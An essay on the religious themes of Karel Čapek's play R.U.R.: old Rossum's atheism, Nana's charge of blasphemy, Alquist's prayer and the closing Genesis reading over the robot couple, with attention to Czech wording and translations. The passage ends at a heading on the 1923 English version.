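# Religion and playing God in Karel Čapek's R.U.R.

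## Čapek, religion and the idea of an artificial man, up to 1920

The Czech writer Karel Čapek (1890–1938) published his play *R.U.R.* in Prague in the autumn of 1920, and its first performances followed in January 1921. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company in the play that makes artificial workers. The word "robot" comes from the play. Čapek had thought of calling the workers *laboři*, from the Latin for labour, but his brother Josef, a painter, suggested *roboti*, from *robota*, Czech for drudgery or the forced labour of serfs.

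People mostly remember *R.U.R.* as a story about technology turning on its makers, but it also contains a good deal of religion. The inventor is an atheist who wants to prove that God is unnecessary. The one human the robots spare is a man who prays, and in the last scene he reads Genesis over two robots in love. One can read the play as a drama in which humans seize God's role as maker of life and suffer for it. One can also suspect that it uses religion only for its vocabulary and is about something else, such as work or the end of the human race.

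### The plot and the texts

Old Rossum, a scientist, goes to a remote island to study marine life and discovers a substance that behaves like living matter, though its chemistry is different. He sets out to copy a human being in every detail. His nephew, young Rossum, sees that the discovery could make money, and he invents the robot by leaving out everything a worker does not need.

Both men are dead when the play opens. Harry Domin runs the island factory, and Helena Glory arrives on behalf of a League of Humanity that wants to free the robots. She marries Domin. Ten years later, robots do the world's work and fight its wars, and people have stopped having children. Nana, Helena's pious old nurse, loathes the robots, and Alquist, the company's builder, also has doubts. Dr Gall has been making more advanced robots, including the rebellious Radius and another named Helena. Then the human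 Helena burns the formula for making robots. The robots rise and kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do.

But the robots cannot reproduce, and without the formula they will die out. They beg Alquist to rediscover it, but he fails, even after cutting up living robots. When he threatens to dissect the robot Helena and a robot called Primus, each begs to die in the other's place. Alquist sees that they love each other and sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

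The usurpation reading comes easily to anyone retelling this. Seton Hill University's *RUR*, an online guide to the play, describes old Rossum as bent on taking over the Creator's role. (The guide also makes the Rossums father and son; in the Czech they are uncle and nephew.)

The robots in R.U.R. are made of flesh, not metal. The factory mixes their skin in kneading troughs, grows livers and brains in vats and spins nerves on bobbins, and workers then assemble the parts much as they would a car. On her first visit, Helena cannot tell a robot secretary from a woman. Because the robots are living matter and look human, making them rivals God's creation of Adam, whereas building a mechanical automaton would rival the work of a clockmaker.

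This report refers to two texts of the play. "The full text" means the Czech play of 1920, in David Wyllie's English translation. Horáková's *Moderní mýtus a komedie záměny* (2004) quotes its subtitle, which describes a collective drama with an opening comedy and three acts. English editions call the opening comedy the prologue. "The 1923 English version" means the shortened stage text that Paul Selver translated and the director Nigel Playfair adapted. Playfair renumbered the acts. The prologue became Act One, the Czech Acts One and Two became Acts Two and Three, and the Czech Act Three became a shorter epilogue.

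Čapek revised the Czech text in 1921, and Claudia Novack-Jones translated that revision without cuts in 1989. Peter Majer and Cathy Porter produced another complete English text in 1999, and Wyllie's followed in 2006. MIT Press published Štěpán Šimek's translation of the 1920 edition in 2024.

### A grandmother, a father and three kinds of religion

Čapek was a Roman Catholic by denomination. *Robots, Extinction, and Salvation* (Odorčák and Bakošová 2021) traces his difficulties with the faith to his childhood home, where his devout grandmother argued about religion with his scientifically minded father, a factory doctor. Čapek sided with his father. As a student he joined the Czech branch of Free Thought, a secularist movement, and he was radically anticlerical. Religion interested him at that stage mainly as a social fact. He saw the churches as part of the old hierarchies of Austria-Hungary,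 which he thought had to go.

Karel Čapek admired his father, Antonín, and sided with him against the clergy, but he came to reject his father's materialism and positivism (the view that science is the only real source of knowledge). By 1918 he had written a study of pragmatism, the philosophy of William James and John Dewey. Pragmatism attracted him because it put practical life before abstract systems, and he looked at religion in much the same way.

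Čapek never wrote a systematic work on religion, so his view has to be pieced together from stories, newspaper articles and letters, many of them ironic. In 1920, the year of the play, he had Pontius Pilate express Čapek's own theory of truth. Odorčák and Bakošová sort this material into three kinds of religiousness. *Political* religiosity is faith tied to power. Čapek thought it dangerous and saw it as the worship of unlimited power. *Practical* religiosity, which he saw in his grandmother, is a belief that people live rather than profess, and it shows in moral seriousness and a wish for fairness. He respected it but also teased it, as he does with Nana in *R.U.R.* *Spiritual* religiosity reached him through Tolstoy, whom he described in a 1909 piece as a thinker out of his time who had nonetheless grasped the force of human sympathy. In this conception, a person gets beyond the self by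 uniting with others, and altruism is the sign that this has happened.

The evidence is a little less tidy than the scheme. Much of what Odorčák and Bakošová cite for the political and practical kinds comes from a 1926 letter to the Catholic writer Jaroslav Durych. Čapek wrote it six years after the play, during a quarrel in which he had every reason to hold up his grandmother's religion against Durych's. Still, the Tolstoy piece is early, and he was already writing favourably of a "humble religion" in 1918, so his respect for lived faith does seem to predate the play. It is therefore risky to assume that Nana's piety is there only for laughs, or that an anticlerical author must side with his atheist inventor. Alquist also fits the pattern, since Čapek later called him a Tolstoyan.

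### Materialism, Bergson and the problem of death

Materialism is the view that everything, including life and mind, is matter and can be explained without a God or a soul. Its mechanistic form treats a living body as a very complicated machine. If that is right, a good enough chemist ought to be able to make a man, and doing so would be a striking demonstration of the view. It would show that making a man does not require a God, though not that there is no God. Old Rossum is meant to stand for this outlook. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* reproduces a 1923 remark in which Čapek called him a typical representative of nineteenth-century scientific materialism.

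The best-known alternative at the time was vitalism, which denies that physics and chemistry can account for living things. Its most famous spokesman, the French philosopher Henri Bergson, described life in *Creative Evolution* (1907) as a creative impulse, the *élan vital*, that pushes through matter and keeps branching into new forms. On this view, a chemist could identify every ingredient of a living thing without finding what makes it alive.

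Čapek knew Bergson's philosophy well. His longest study of it appeared in three instalments on 30 April, 7 May and 14 May 1920, and he wrote *R.U.R.* on holiday that summer. According to Odorčák and Bakošová's summary of the essay, he approved of a good deal of the philosophy before raising objections. He thought Bergson had loosened the grip of mechanistic psychology, and he found a biology that made room for variety much truer to the world than simple physical determinism.

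Bergson separated intellect from intuition and ranked intuition higher for understanding life. Čapek distrusted any such split because he thought different ways of knowing could each be true without one ranking above the others.

Čapek's more serious complaint is about death. If life is a single current, then a person, or a whole species, is a temporary channel for it, and the current goes on after the channel gives out. Čapek thought this made individuals trivial and explained the variety of life by leaving out the actual creatures that vary. He thought the finality of death was part of what makes each creature a distinct individual. He added that every known religion has a teaching about the last things, which sets the limit of a person's life against something permanent, and that vitalism has none. He credits religions with facing a question that Bergson had skipped, but leaves open whether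 any of them has the answer.

Čapek also objected to the ethics. If living things are offshoots of one life, each competing for its share, then egoism is part of what life is. He replied that this ignores many plain facts, such as ascetics, generous people and fellowship. He also thought egoism was short-sighted, because even the most successful egoist dies, and on egoist terms that is total defeat. He saw selflessness as the way out, since companionship reaches beyond a person's own life and death.

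Odorčák and Bakošová call this salvation through altruism, and they find it again in the last act, where two robots offer to die for each other. The dates support their reading, since the essay and the play are at most a few months apart. But *R.U.R.* should not be read as a dramatization of vitalism. In a 1921 comment translated in Catalano's *I robot di Karel Čapek* (2020), Čapek says that the will to live in his play is a creative, human will and not the biological one of the vitalists. The essay does explain why he might want to write about extinction. On Bergson's view, as Čapek understood it, the end of the human race is a minor event, but *R.U.R.* spends two acts on a handful of people waiting for it.

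### Earlier made men

Prague already had a legend of an artificial man, the golem. The Hebrew word goes back to Psalm 139:16, where it means an unformed body that God has seen, as Ambros explains in *Golemové, roboti a proměny autorství*. Rabbinic commentators applied it to Adam before he received a soul. Medieval Jewish mystics in the German lands then used it for a silent man of clay whom a sage could bring to life with Hebrew words, and they hoped to learn from the ritual how God creates. Murasov (2006), in *Die Entstehung des neuen Menschen aus dem Geiste der Automation*, connects the technique with the *Sefer Yetzirah*, or Book of Creation, which holds that a secret combination of the 22 Hebrew letters can produce life. He describes the technique as a share in God's creative power.

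The sage who makes a golem shares in God's creative power but does not steal it. He imitates God in order to understand him, and his copy remains visibly inferior to God's work. The golem is alive, but it is sexless and lacks the soul that God gives to human beings. In the later legends, above all those about Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, the golem is a servant and protector of the ghetto who can grow dangerously strong, until someone with the right knowledge unmakes him. The moral of these legends seems closer to a call for caution than to a prohibition.

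The charge of sin is explicit in Arthur Holitscher's play *Der Golem* (1908). Ambros writes that Holitscher's rabbi does wrong both as a man and as an artist when he dares to imitate God. He breaks the second commandment, the ban on images, and his presumption leaves him deserted by everyone. In Paul Wegener's 1920 film, however, Rabbi Loew is more a sorcerer than an erring man. By the time Čapek was writing, golem stories did not always involve blasphemy.

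Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is similarly divided. Victor Frankenstein assembles a creature from dead bodies, brings it to life and runs away from it. In her introduction to the 1831 edition, Shelley stated the theme of usurping God's role plainly, writing that any human attempt to mock the Creator's mechanism would be supremely frightful. The story is less clear. The creature tells Frankenstein that it ought to have been his Adam, and it turns to murder only after he and everyone else have rejected it, so a reader can blame him as easily for being a bad father as for being a false god. Frankenstein also begins to make the creature a mate, then tears her apart for fear that the two would breed, whereas *R.U.R.* ends with the robot couple being let go.

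The comparison with Frankenstein owes a lot to the play's American reception; Catalano records a review that spoke of a "Czecho-Slovak Frankenstein". Čapek himself made the comparison with the golem. Horáková (2006), in *85 let Čapkových Robotů a jejich proměn*, quotes him as saying that *R.U.R.* is really the golem legend in modern form, and that the robot is the golem "carried out in factory mass production". Ambros dates the statement to 24 September 1935, in the newspaper *Prager Tagblatt*. Čapek also said that the likeness had struck him only once the play was finished, so his statement is good evidence that the likeness exists but not that he planned it.

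The play does resemble the golem legend. Murasov points to the shapeless giants that the factory made in its early days, and to the colloidal jelly that takes the place of clay. He also notes that the maker in the legend regains control of his creature, whereas Čapek's robots defeat their makers.

Mass production changes the moral question too. If making a golem is a sin, its one maker is to blame, whereas blame for the robots would be shared by an inventor who wanted to refute God, a nephew who wanted to get rich, a board of directors, shareholders and millions of customers. Čapek had been thinking about the industrial side for years. In "The System", a story he and his brother wrote in 1908, a factory owner tries to re-educate human beings into perfect workers, and they revolt. *R.U.R.* adds the attempt to manufacture life, which brings God into the argument.

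Even so, Čapek did not have Rossum make life outright. In a June 1935 newspaper piece that Horáková also quotes, he recalled being tempted to let science produce a living cell in a test tube, but said he did not want to treat that mystery so lightly, partly out of respect for life. He instead had Rossum synthesise a different organic substance, one in which life might have developed if it had not taken another path at the start. Read this way, Rossum has found a second method of creation rather than stolen God's.

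## Rossum's atheism, Nana's condemnation and Alquist's prayer in the 1920 text

### The two Rossums

Old Rossum never appears on stage. The audience hears about him mainly from Domin, who is trying to impress Helena and admits that he understands none of the physiology. Domin tells her that the old man was mad and meant to make real people, which the schoolbooks leave out.

Domin's verb for this ambition is stronger in Czech than in English. Selver and Playfair, in Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1923), have old Rossum wanting to become a "scientific substitute for God". Wyllie, in Čapek's *R.U.R.* (2010), has him wanting "to take the place of God". Project Gutenberg's Czech text, Čapek's *R.U.R.* (2004), has *sesadit*, to depose, the verb for removing a king. A substitute can step into an empty post, but nobody can depose a ruler who does not exist, so Domin gives a convinced atheist an aim that presupposes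 God. (The phrase is Domin's and not Rossum's, and it may be no more than a joke at the old man's expense.)

In the 1923 version, Domin then says old Rossum hoped to prove that God was "no longer necessary", as if science had made him redundant. In Čapek's Czech, Rossum hoped to prove that there had been no need for any God. That is a claim about how human beings came to exist, and it explains his strange thoroughness. To show that matter could have produced man without help, he had to make a man, not just something useful that resembled one. So he set out to copy the appendix, the tonsils, the sexual organs and even the navel, which is only a scar left by birth.

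Old Rossum's results were poor. His artificial dog looked something like a stunted calf and died within days. His artificial man took ten years to make and lived for three days, although he had everything inside him that a man has. This was astonishing chemistry, but it fell well short of the human being "just like you or me" that Rossum's proof required. His nephew then shut him in a laboratory, where the old man cursed him, botched two more monsters and died. This is a curious start for a drama about punished presumption, because the one character who deliberately sets out to unseat God dies of no stated cause, long before the catastrophe.

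Young Rossum has no quarrel with God, but he thinks it ridiculous to spend ten years making a man when Nature is quicker. He makes his money by leaving out whatever doesn't help a man weave or add up, such as feeling happy, playing the violin and going for walks. Domin compares the product to a petrol engine without tassels. Young Rossum's uncle needed those useless parts to make his point about God. Without them, the nephew's robots are not copies of the creature that God supposedly made, so they prove nothing about God either way.

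Helena objects that people say man is God's work. Her Czech word for "work" is *výrobek*, a manufactured product, which Domin has just used for the engineer's goods, so she has already half accepted his terms. Domin replies that this is so much the worse, because God had no idea about modern technology. He then says that young Rossum "was playing at God", referring to a line of workers four metres tall whose arms and legs kept snapping off. He calls these giants *Nadroboti*, super-robots. In Act Two, Alquist uses the same prefix in *Nadlidi*, superhumans, his word for what Domin had hoped to make of the human race.

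### Domin's paradise

Domin mocks God but has a theology of his own. He predicts that within ten years the robots will make so much of everything that nothing will have a price, and people will do only what they love. Alquist protests that this sounds too much like paradise, and that there was something good in serving and something great in humility. In the Czech text he begins with "Domine, Domine!", which is the ordinary way to address someone named Domin but is also Latin for "Lord, Lord".

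Domin also repeats a name in his answer, "Adame, Adame!" In Genesis 3, after Adam eats the forbidden fruit, God tells him that he will eat bread in the sweat of his face until he returns to the ground, and drives him out of Eden. Čapek has Domin speak to Adam as God did and revoke the punishment. Domin promises that Adam will no longer eat his bread in sweat or know hunger, tiredness or humiliation. Adam will return to the paradise where the Lord's hand fed him, with nothing to do but perfect himself, and he will be lord of creation.

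Wyllie turns this into a remark about Adam in the third person. The change removes the prologue's clearest sign that anybody is taking over God's role, a role taken by the managing director rather than the atheist Rossum. In the 1994 Czech edition, Busman responds "Amen" and Fabry "So be it", like a congregation. Neither response appears in the Gutenberg text or in Wyllie, perhaps because the editions follow different versions of a play that Čapek revised.

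In Genesis 3, God also punishes Eve by making her bear children in pain. Domin does not mention this, but a few minutes earlier Fabry tells Helena that giving birth by machine is great progress and that childhood is, technically speaking, a waste of time. Ten years later, people have stopped having children.

When the robots form a union, Domin continues to imitate the God of Genesis. He plans new factories that will make "national" robots of different colours and languages, so that they can never understand one another. In Genesis 11, God likewise confuses the language of the builders of the tower of Babel. Helena finds the plan horrible, but Domin says he needs another hundred years, whatever the consequences.

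Domin is a blasphemer, but he also has a humane ideal. In Act Two, with the robots at the fence, he still insists that ending the slavery of labour was not a bad dream. He says he hated poverty and humiliation and wanted no one to go stupid at somebody else's machine. Alquist does not dispute the ideal, but replies that neither Rossum shared it, since the old man cared about his godless tricks and the young one about his billions, and that the shareholders dream only of dividends.

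The directors treat the timetable as their own scripture. When a mail ship comes into view right on schedule, Hallemeier, the company's robot psychologist, declares that if the timetable holds, God's laws hold, and that the timetable is worth more than the Gospel. The ship docks exactly on time, but it carries only leaflets calling on robots to exterminate mankind.

### Nana's case against the robots

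Nana condemns the robots in bursts, some of them while she does up Helena's dress, but her argument is consistent. She says the Devil put it into people's heads to make these creatures by machine. She argues that God made human beings in his own image (Genesis 1:27), so manufacturing human shapes insults him and dishonours the image. As evidence, she points out that the dog howls at the robots' smell and will not take meat from them, and that the horse shies. In her view, the dog knows that he comes from God and is better than the robots. She adds that robots, unlike even dogs, have no young.

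Helena then reads in a newspaper that another week has passed without a recorded birth, and Nana takes this as God's judgment. She says that people dared, out of devilish pride, to create like God, and that God, who once drove man out of paradise, will now drive him out of the whole world. Čapek gives her the words *jako bohové*, "as gods", which echo the serpent's promise to Eve in Genesis 3:5. Wyllie's translation, "like God", hides the allusion. Domin believes that he is undoing the Fall, but Nana draws on the same chapter of Genesis to accuse him of repeating it.

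Nana's argument has weak points. When Helena observes that a dog has no reason, Nana only repeats that he is better than a robot. Nana is also unsure what robots are. She calls them scarecrows, but also heathens, and complains that Radius has no Christian name. A heathen is a person whom a priest could baptise. If robots are heathens, they might bear God's image themselves, and Nana's loathing would then dishonour that image.

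Nana's point about offspring is crueller than she seems to notice. If having no young shows that the robots are outside God's creation, the same is true of Helena, who is childless after ten years of marriage. Nana more or less says so when she tells Helena that God knows very well why he gave her no child. Helena asks what she has done to deserve it. The question is fair, since she came to the island to free the robots and has never made one, but Nana only tells her not to blaspheme.

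Čapek plays much of this for laughs. Nana talks in broad dialect, which Wyllie translates into a sort of Cockney, and reads the newspaper aloud syllable by syllable. When Helena, surprised by the flowers in her room, asks what day it is, Nana says it must be the Day of Judgement. It is in fact the last day of human civilisation. Nana expects a distant war to reach the island, and it does before evening. In Act Two the electric light fails and she bursts in shouting that the hour of judgement has come, just before the robots storm the house. Helena has already warned Domin not to underrate Nana, saying that a thousand years speak through her and only the present day through the men.

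Too much of Nana's prediction comes true for her to be only a comic figure. But she sees God's punishment in every headline, including one about a Balkan war on the same page, so she was bound to be right eventually. She expects a disaster but has no idea where it will come from, and she dismisses the news item that mattered. When she reads that robots in Le Havre have formed their first organisation, she decides that it cannot be important because she does not understand it.

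The disaster also does not look much like a judgement on the guilty. By Act Three the robots can find no living human except Alquist, so Nana's piety has not saved her. The worst atrocity reported in the newspaper, the massacre of more than 700,000 civilians, apparently followed a commander's order, and Helena points out that humans gave that order.

### Alquist's prayer

Alquist dislikes progress as much as Nana does, and he is sorry to hear that her thick prayer book has no prayer against it. He has made up his own prayer.

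Alquist first thanks God for making him tired, though Domin wants to abolish such tiredness. He then asks God to enlighten Domin and all who go astray. Unlike Nana, who only threatens the sinners, Alquist works alongside them and wants them to see their mistake. Next he asks God to destroy their work and help people return to worry and labour, in effect asking for Adam's sentence to stand. He prays that God will keep the human race from ruin and people's souls and bodies from harm. He also asks God to "free us from the robots", in Wyllie's translation. The Czech, *zbav nás Robotů*, is close to *zbav nás od zlého*, the "deliver us from evil" of the Lord's Prayer, with robots in place of evil. Last, he asks God to protect Helena, whom every man on the island loves.

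Almost none of this happens. Domin never repents, the robots kill Helena, and the human race perishes. The request for the destruction of the work is fulfilled within about an hour, when Helena burns the manuscript. This leaves the people he prays for with nothing to bargain with.

When Helena asks Alquist whether he really believes, he says he is not entirely sure. He prays anyway because it is better than thinking, and he says it can be enough for the peace of his soul. If he saw mankind perishing, which he says he already does, he would lay bricks, pray and wait for a miracle, though he concedes that this would not save anyone.

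In Čapek's Czech, Helena then tells Alquist that this is all terribly virtuous, but for other people and for the world somewhat *neplodné* (barren). He replies that barrenness is becoming the last achievement of the human race, and a little later concedes that waiting for a miracle is barren too. Wyllie's translation loses Helena's criticism of Alquist by having her ask instead about the whole world becoming sterile. The criticism matters because Čapek judged religion largely by what it did in people's lives, and Alquist's prayer consoles him but changes nothing.

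Alquist's praise of toil has a similar limit. He thinks it more decent to lay one brick than to draw up plans that are too big, and he says the weight of a brick does his soul good. But he is the head of construction, and he chooses to climb the scaffolding when he feels anxious. Domin is talking about people who must dig coal or starve, and Alquist never explains why their exhaustion is good for them.

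### Sodom, or why the births stop

When Helena asks why women have stopped having children, Alquist loses his temper and says it is because people are in paradise. No one needs to work or suffer, he says, food goes straight into their mouths, and the whole world has become "Harry Domin's Sodom". In Czech he calls it a *zlořečený ráj*, an accursed paradise, which implies that a new curse has replaced the one lifted from Adam.

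Alquist's complaint is closer to Ezekiel 16:49, where the sins of Sodom are pride, plenty of bread, idleness and neglect of the poor, than to the sexual sin most readers associate with the city, although he does speak of a bestial orgy. He adds that people no longer grow old through work, children or poverty. (Wyllie mistakes the verb and writes that they no longer "take care of" these things.) Alquist seems to think that people whom life does not wear out have no reason to produce successors. He ends by saying that women will not bear children to men who are superfluous.

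Dr Gall, the company's physiologist, first says that nobody knows the explanation. When Helena presses him, he says that the world has more labour than it needs and that man is really a relic. He then starts to say that it is as if making robots had offended Nature, but he breaks off and finishes the sentence only because she insists. His Czech verb, *urazila se*, shares a root with *urážka*, Nana's word for the insult to God. He has reached the same conclusion as Nana, except that he speaks of Nature instead of God, and he seems embarrassed by it.

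None of these explanations for the lack of births is very good. Idleness or uselessness might make people lose interest in having families, but it would hardly reduce births to nothing, and it does not fit Helena, who wants a child. Nana's explanation, that God is punishing people, covers Helena, but it requires God to punish people who have done nothing wrong. Gall's claim that Nature is offended is either a figure of speech or an appeal to another deity. Čapek supplies no medical finding that would settle the matter. The obvious test would be to stop making robots and see whether births resumed, but Gall says that people would lynch anyone who proposed this, and that it may already be too late to go back.

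### The burning of the manuscript

Helena decides to act after Gall confirms that the magnificent new flowers in her room are sterile and Alquist compares mankind to a barren blossom. She has Nana light a fire in the middle of summer and returns with armfuls of yellowed paper, both copies of old Rossum's manuscript.

Helena does not tell Nana what the papers are. She asks what Nana would do if they were a fortune in money, and Nana says she would burn them. When Helena asks about the greatest invention in the world, Nana says she would burn that too, because all inventions are against God and it is blasphemy to try to improve on his world. This would condemn not only robots but also the spectacles Nana uses to read the newspaper. She asks in horror what the papers were only after the last sheet has burned and she sees Helena's face.

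Minutes later the men explain that they had meant to sail away with the manuscript, let the factory stand idle for a month and dictate terms, since the robots cannot reproduce without the manuscript. Gall calls it "our trump card". In Act Two, with escape cut off, Busman proposes to trade it for the lives of the thirty or so people on the island. Fabry, Gall and Hallemeier vote to sell. Alquist says only "The will of God". Domin agrees to the sale, goes to the safe and finds it empty. He can rake only a scrap with half an instruction on it out of the fireplace, and Gall cannot reconstruct the rest.

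The bargain might have failed anyway, since the robots had orders to kill everyone and Busman himself warned that they might find the manuscript without making a deal. But they wanted it badly, and in Act Three they offer Alquist anything for the formula. Nana was right that the invention was ruinous, but her advice led to the loss of the one thing that might have saved the household she was trying to protect.

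The burning can still be defended. Once the men recover from the shock, Fabry tells Helena that she did well, because the robots will now die out within twenty years and even a few savages on some small island could begin again. Domin himself had said that selling the manuscript would mean the end of human history. This defence depends on people surviving somewhere, but the robots later search the world on Alquist's behalf and find no one.

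The men share the blame with piety. Helena did not know that the papers could be traded for lives, because the men had decided that such matters were not for her. When they tell her about the plan, she asks repeatedly why nobody had said so. Domin also excludes her from the vote, saying that it is too great a responsibility, when she alone in the room knows that the papers are gone.

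## Souls, Adam and Eve, and Genesis in the last act, and the English version of 1923

### "We became souls"

When Act Three opens, Alquist has made no progress in reconstructing the burned formula. He keeps trying because, if there are no people, he wants at least robots to exist as man's shadow and likeness.

The robots have killed their manufacturers and now want to make robots themselves, so five members of their Central Committee come to press Alquist. Radius reports that their machines turn out only bloody lumps, with skin that won't stick to the flesh and flesh that won't stick to the bones. Dennis Jerz (1999), in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, sees a reversal of the miracle of the dry bones in Ezekiel 37, where God covers a valley of bones with flesh and skin and then gives the bodies breath. Damon, who heads the robot government, wants to solve the problem with more machinery.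 In Čapek's Czech he promises to build a thousand *parní matky*, "steam mothers", and pour out a river of robots. Wyllie translates the phrase as steam machines, which drops the reference to mothers.

Alquist tells the robots that they are machines, not life. One answers that they used to be machines, but that horror and pain have changed them: *stali jsme se dušemi*, "we became souls". In Wyllie's translation they obtain a soul, as if it were a missing part. The Czech is closer to Genesis 2:7, where God breathes into a man made of dust and the man becomes a living soul. Here pain takes the place of God's breath. In the prologue, Gall gives an industrial reason for introducing pain. Robots damage themselves because they feel almost nothing, and he wants pain to protect them from accidents. When Helena asks why he doesn't give them souls instead, he says that this is beyond the company's power.

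The other robots describe the change differently. One says that thoughts come to them from outside, and another calls humans their fathers and says that the voice in them that laments and speaks of eternity is a human voice. They have an obvious motive for claiming kinship, since they need Alquist's help and have just threatened to kill him. But a robot that only wanted the formula would have little reason to mention eternity. Alquist is unmoved. When they ask for what people have left them, he says there is nothing.

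Alquist is no more receptive when the robots explain the killing. They wanted to be like people, and Damon says that this requires killing and ruling, as any history book shows. Alquist replies, addressing the dead Domin, that nothing is more alien to man than his image. Fabry told Helena in the prologue that nothing was more alien to man than a robot, and Alquist changes only the last word. The new word, *obraz*, is also the word for "image" in the Czech text of Genesis 1:27, the verse behind Nana's complaint that robots dishonour God's image. The remark is a weak answer to Damon, because Damon has just pointed out a resemblance between robots and people, and Alquist doesn't dispute the history.

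### Damon on the table

Damon insists that Alquist experiment on living robots. Alquist loses patience and orders him to the dissecting room. Damon asks why it has to be him, then goes. Alquist prays for strength and asks that the deed not be in vain, then starts cutting. Damon screams but keeps telling him to cut. Alquist runs out, and Damon staggers after him in a bloody sheet, stammering that it is better to live.

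In the prologue, the robot typist Sulla says that she does not know what death is and that she would stop moving if someone cut her open. Damon, by contrast, plainly values his life, so he has a good claim to a soul if a soul includes a will to live.

Alquist prays for strength but cannot finish the dissection, which may be the best answer his prayer could have had. He washes his hands frantically, and *R.U.R. Restored and Reconsidered* (Abrash, 1991) compares him to Lady Macbeth. He once laid bricks for the good of his soul, but now he calls his hands bloody claws and asks how hands that loved good work could have done this. He lies down to sleep, lamenting that this is the end of life.

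### The test of Primus and Helena

Two robots, Primus and Helena, come into the laboratory at sunrise. Primus studies Alquist's formulas, which he calls the greatest thing in the world. Helena tells him to leave the secret of life alone and come and look at the sun. Everyone tells her that she is no good for any work, so by factory standards she is a failure. She has found an abandoned house with an overgrown garden, where two dogs lick her hands and she holds their puppies in her lap. Nana took a dog's dislike of robots as proof against them, a test that Helena unknowingly passes.

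Helena's laughter wakes Alquist, who thinks she and Primus are people. He learns that Gall made them both, and then he orders Primus to take Helena to the dissecting room.

Domin gave the same order in the prologue, when he told the robot Marius to have Sulla cut open to prove that she was not a woman. Both robots were willing, and Marius did not know what pity was. (Domin had supposed that the historical Marius and Sulla were lovers, but they were Roman generals who fought each other.) Primus, by contrast, picks up a heavy pestle and threatens to smash Alquist's head, then kneels and offers himself in Helena's place. He argues that he will do just as well because he and Helena were made on the same day from the same material. He is treating robots as interchangeable, as the factory did, in order to save the one he cannot replace.

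Alquist tells Primus that it is better to live, repeating Damon's words. Primus says that he does not want to live without Helena. Alquist then tells Helena that he will dissect Primus. She weeps, offers to go in his place and threatens to jump out of the window if he goes. When Primus says that they belong to each other, Alquist answers *Ty jsi řekl*, "you have said it", the reply that Jesus gives to Judas and to the high priest in Matthew 26. Wyllie translates this as "You're quite right", which loses the biblical allusion.

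The two offers go further than Damon, who learned to value his own life, because each of the lovers values the other's life more than their own. This fits the praise of selflessness in Čapek's essay on Bergson. But love for one person is a narrow kind of selflessness. Primus's first response, though easy to excuse, is to threaten the last man on earth.

### The sixth day

Alquist pushes the couple out of the door, calls them Adam and Eve, and tells them to be husband and wife. Leaving the laboratory is a release for them, whereas the biblical Adam and Eve had to leave the garden as a punishment.

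Alone, he pours the test tubes out on the floor, throws his scientific books after them and opens a Bible. He reads three verses from Genesis 1:

- Verse 27, in which God creates human beings in his own image, male and female.
- Verse 28, in which God blesses them, tells them to be fruitful and fill the earth, and gives them dominion over the animals.
- Verse 31, in which God sees that everything he has made is very good, and the sixth day ends.

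Alquist skips the two verses in between, in which God assigns plants as food. On the sixth day God makes land animals and then human beings, before resting on the seventh. Alquist calls the sixth day a feast and a day of grace. For him human history has gone back to its first day, and he stops reading well before the serpent appears.

The first two verses each raise a difficulty. Reading verse 27 over a pair of robots implies that they bear God's image, though Alquist never says so, and an hour or two earlier he had called the robots an image alien even to man. Verse 28 gives them permission to rule, and its Czech verb, *panovat*, is the one Damon used when he said that anyone who wants to be human must kill and rule. Alquist, who has known the pair for only a few minutes, is trusting that people who would die for each other will use dominion better than Domin or Damon did.

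Alquist then kneels and begins the Song of Simeon, "Lord, now lettest Thou Thy servant depart in peace". In Luke 2, old Simeon says these words with the infant Jesus in his arms, after the Holy Spirit has promised him that he will not die before he sees the Messiah. The prayer suits Alquist because he is old and worn out, and until now he has had no good reason to die in peace. He calls himself God's most *zbytečný* servant. Wyllie translates this as "worthless", but the word means "superfluous", and Domin used it for everything young Rossum left out of the robots.

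Simeon sees only a baby and takes the rest on trust, much as Alquist sees only a beginning. Alquist leaves out the end of Simeon's song, which calls salvation a light for the Gentiles (people outside Israel). That line would have suited him well, since Nana used to call the robots heathens.

Alquist breaks off the prayer to ask Rossum, Fabry and Gall what great thing they ever invented compared with this first couple, who invented love. He then calls out to Nature and to his dead friends that life will not perish. It will begin again from love, naked and tiny, and will have no use for human cities, factories, art or ideas. Wyllie's translation has "all this will not pass away", which reverses the Czech, where only life survives. When Alquist returns to Simeon's words, he adds that his eyes have seen God's salvation *skrze lásku*, "through love".

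Salvation in this speech means that life goes on, not that anyone is saved from sin or promised an afterlife. Alquist names love as its source because he has just seen love give two robots a reason to live, which the formula could not do.

Alquist's hope comes close to the consolation that Čapek had rejected in Bergson, that life flows on past the dead. Alquist too says that only we have perished and life has not. But he puts his hope in two particular people who refuse to let each other go, and he keeps returning to the friends he has lost. It is debatable whether that is enough of a difference, since the human race is still gone.

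### Miracle or engineering

Alquist treats the couple's love as grace, but Gall helped bring it about. In Act Two he confesses that he secretly changed the robots' character, mainly by making them more irritable. Helena Glory then says that she asked him to. She had wanted him to give the robots souls, hoping that robots more like people would understand people and not hate them. Domin objects that this has nothing to do with souls. Gall had told her that he could alter only a "physiological correlate", the bodily condition that accompanies a mental state.

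Gall treated only a few hundred robots, including Radius, so the work that produced the leader of the revolt probably also made the lovers possible. This counts in favour of engineering. It also makes Alquist's question to the inventors unfair, because Gall built the couple that Alquist contrasts with Gall's inventions.

But Gall did not design the love. Jerz recounts that Gall thought the robot Helena, if she ever woke up, would hate him for making her beautiful with a body incapable of love or childbirth. He was wrong at least about love. He probably supplied the conditions for something he had neither planned nor understood. Čapek gives no way to choose between a believer's view that this was a miracle and a materialist's view that it was a side effect. The only witness is an exhausted man who longs to see human beings again.

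Gall may still have been right about childbirth. The robots tell Alquist that people did not make them able to breed, and nothing in the scene shows that this pair is different. Helena's fondness for puppies is at most a hint that they are. The best robots last about twenty years, so if these two are sterile, Alquist's new Genesis will end within a generation. Birds and dogs would still live on, but Alquist means more than that when he says life will not perish.

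Alquist blesses the robots but does not pardon their manufacture. He reads the words "very good" from Genesis over two manufactured beings, so he has given up Nana's view that their existence is an insult to God. But he empties the test tubes first, and he values the couple because he believes they will reproduce without a factory. Creation returns to ordinary birth, which was Nana's standard. It is harder to say whether he returns it to God or to Nature, since he addresses both and credits the couple themselves with inventing love.

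### What English audiences got

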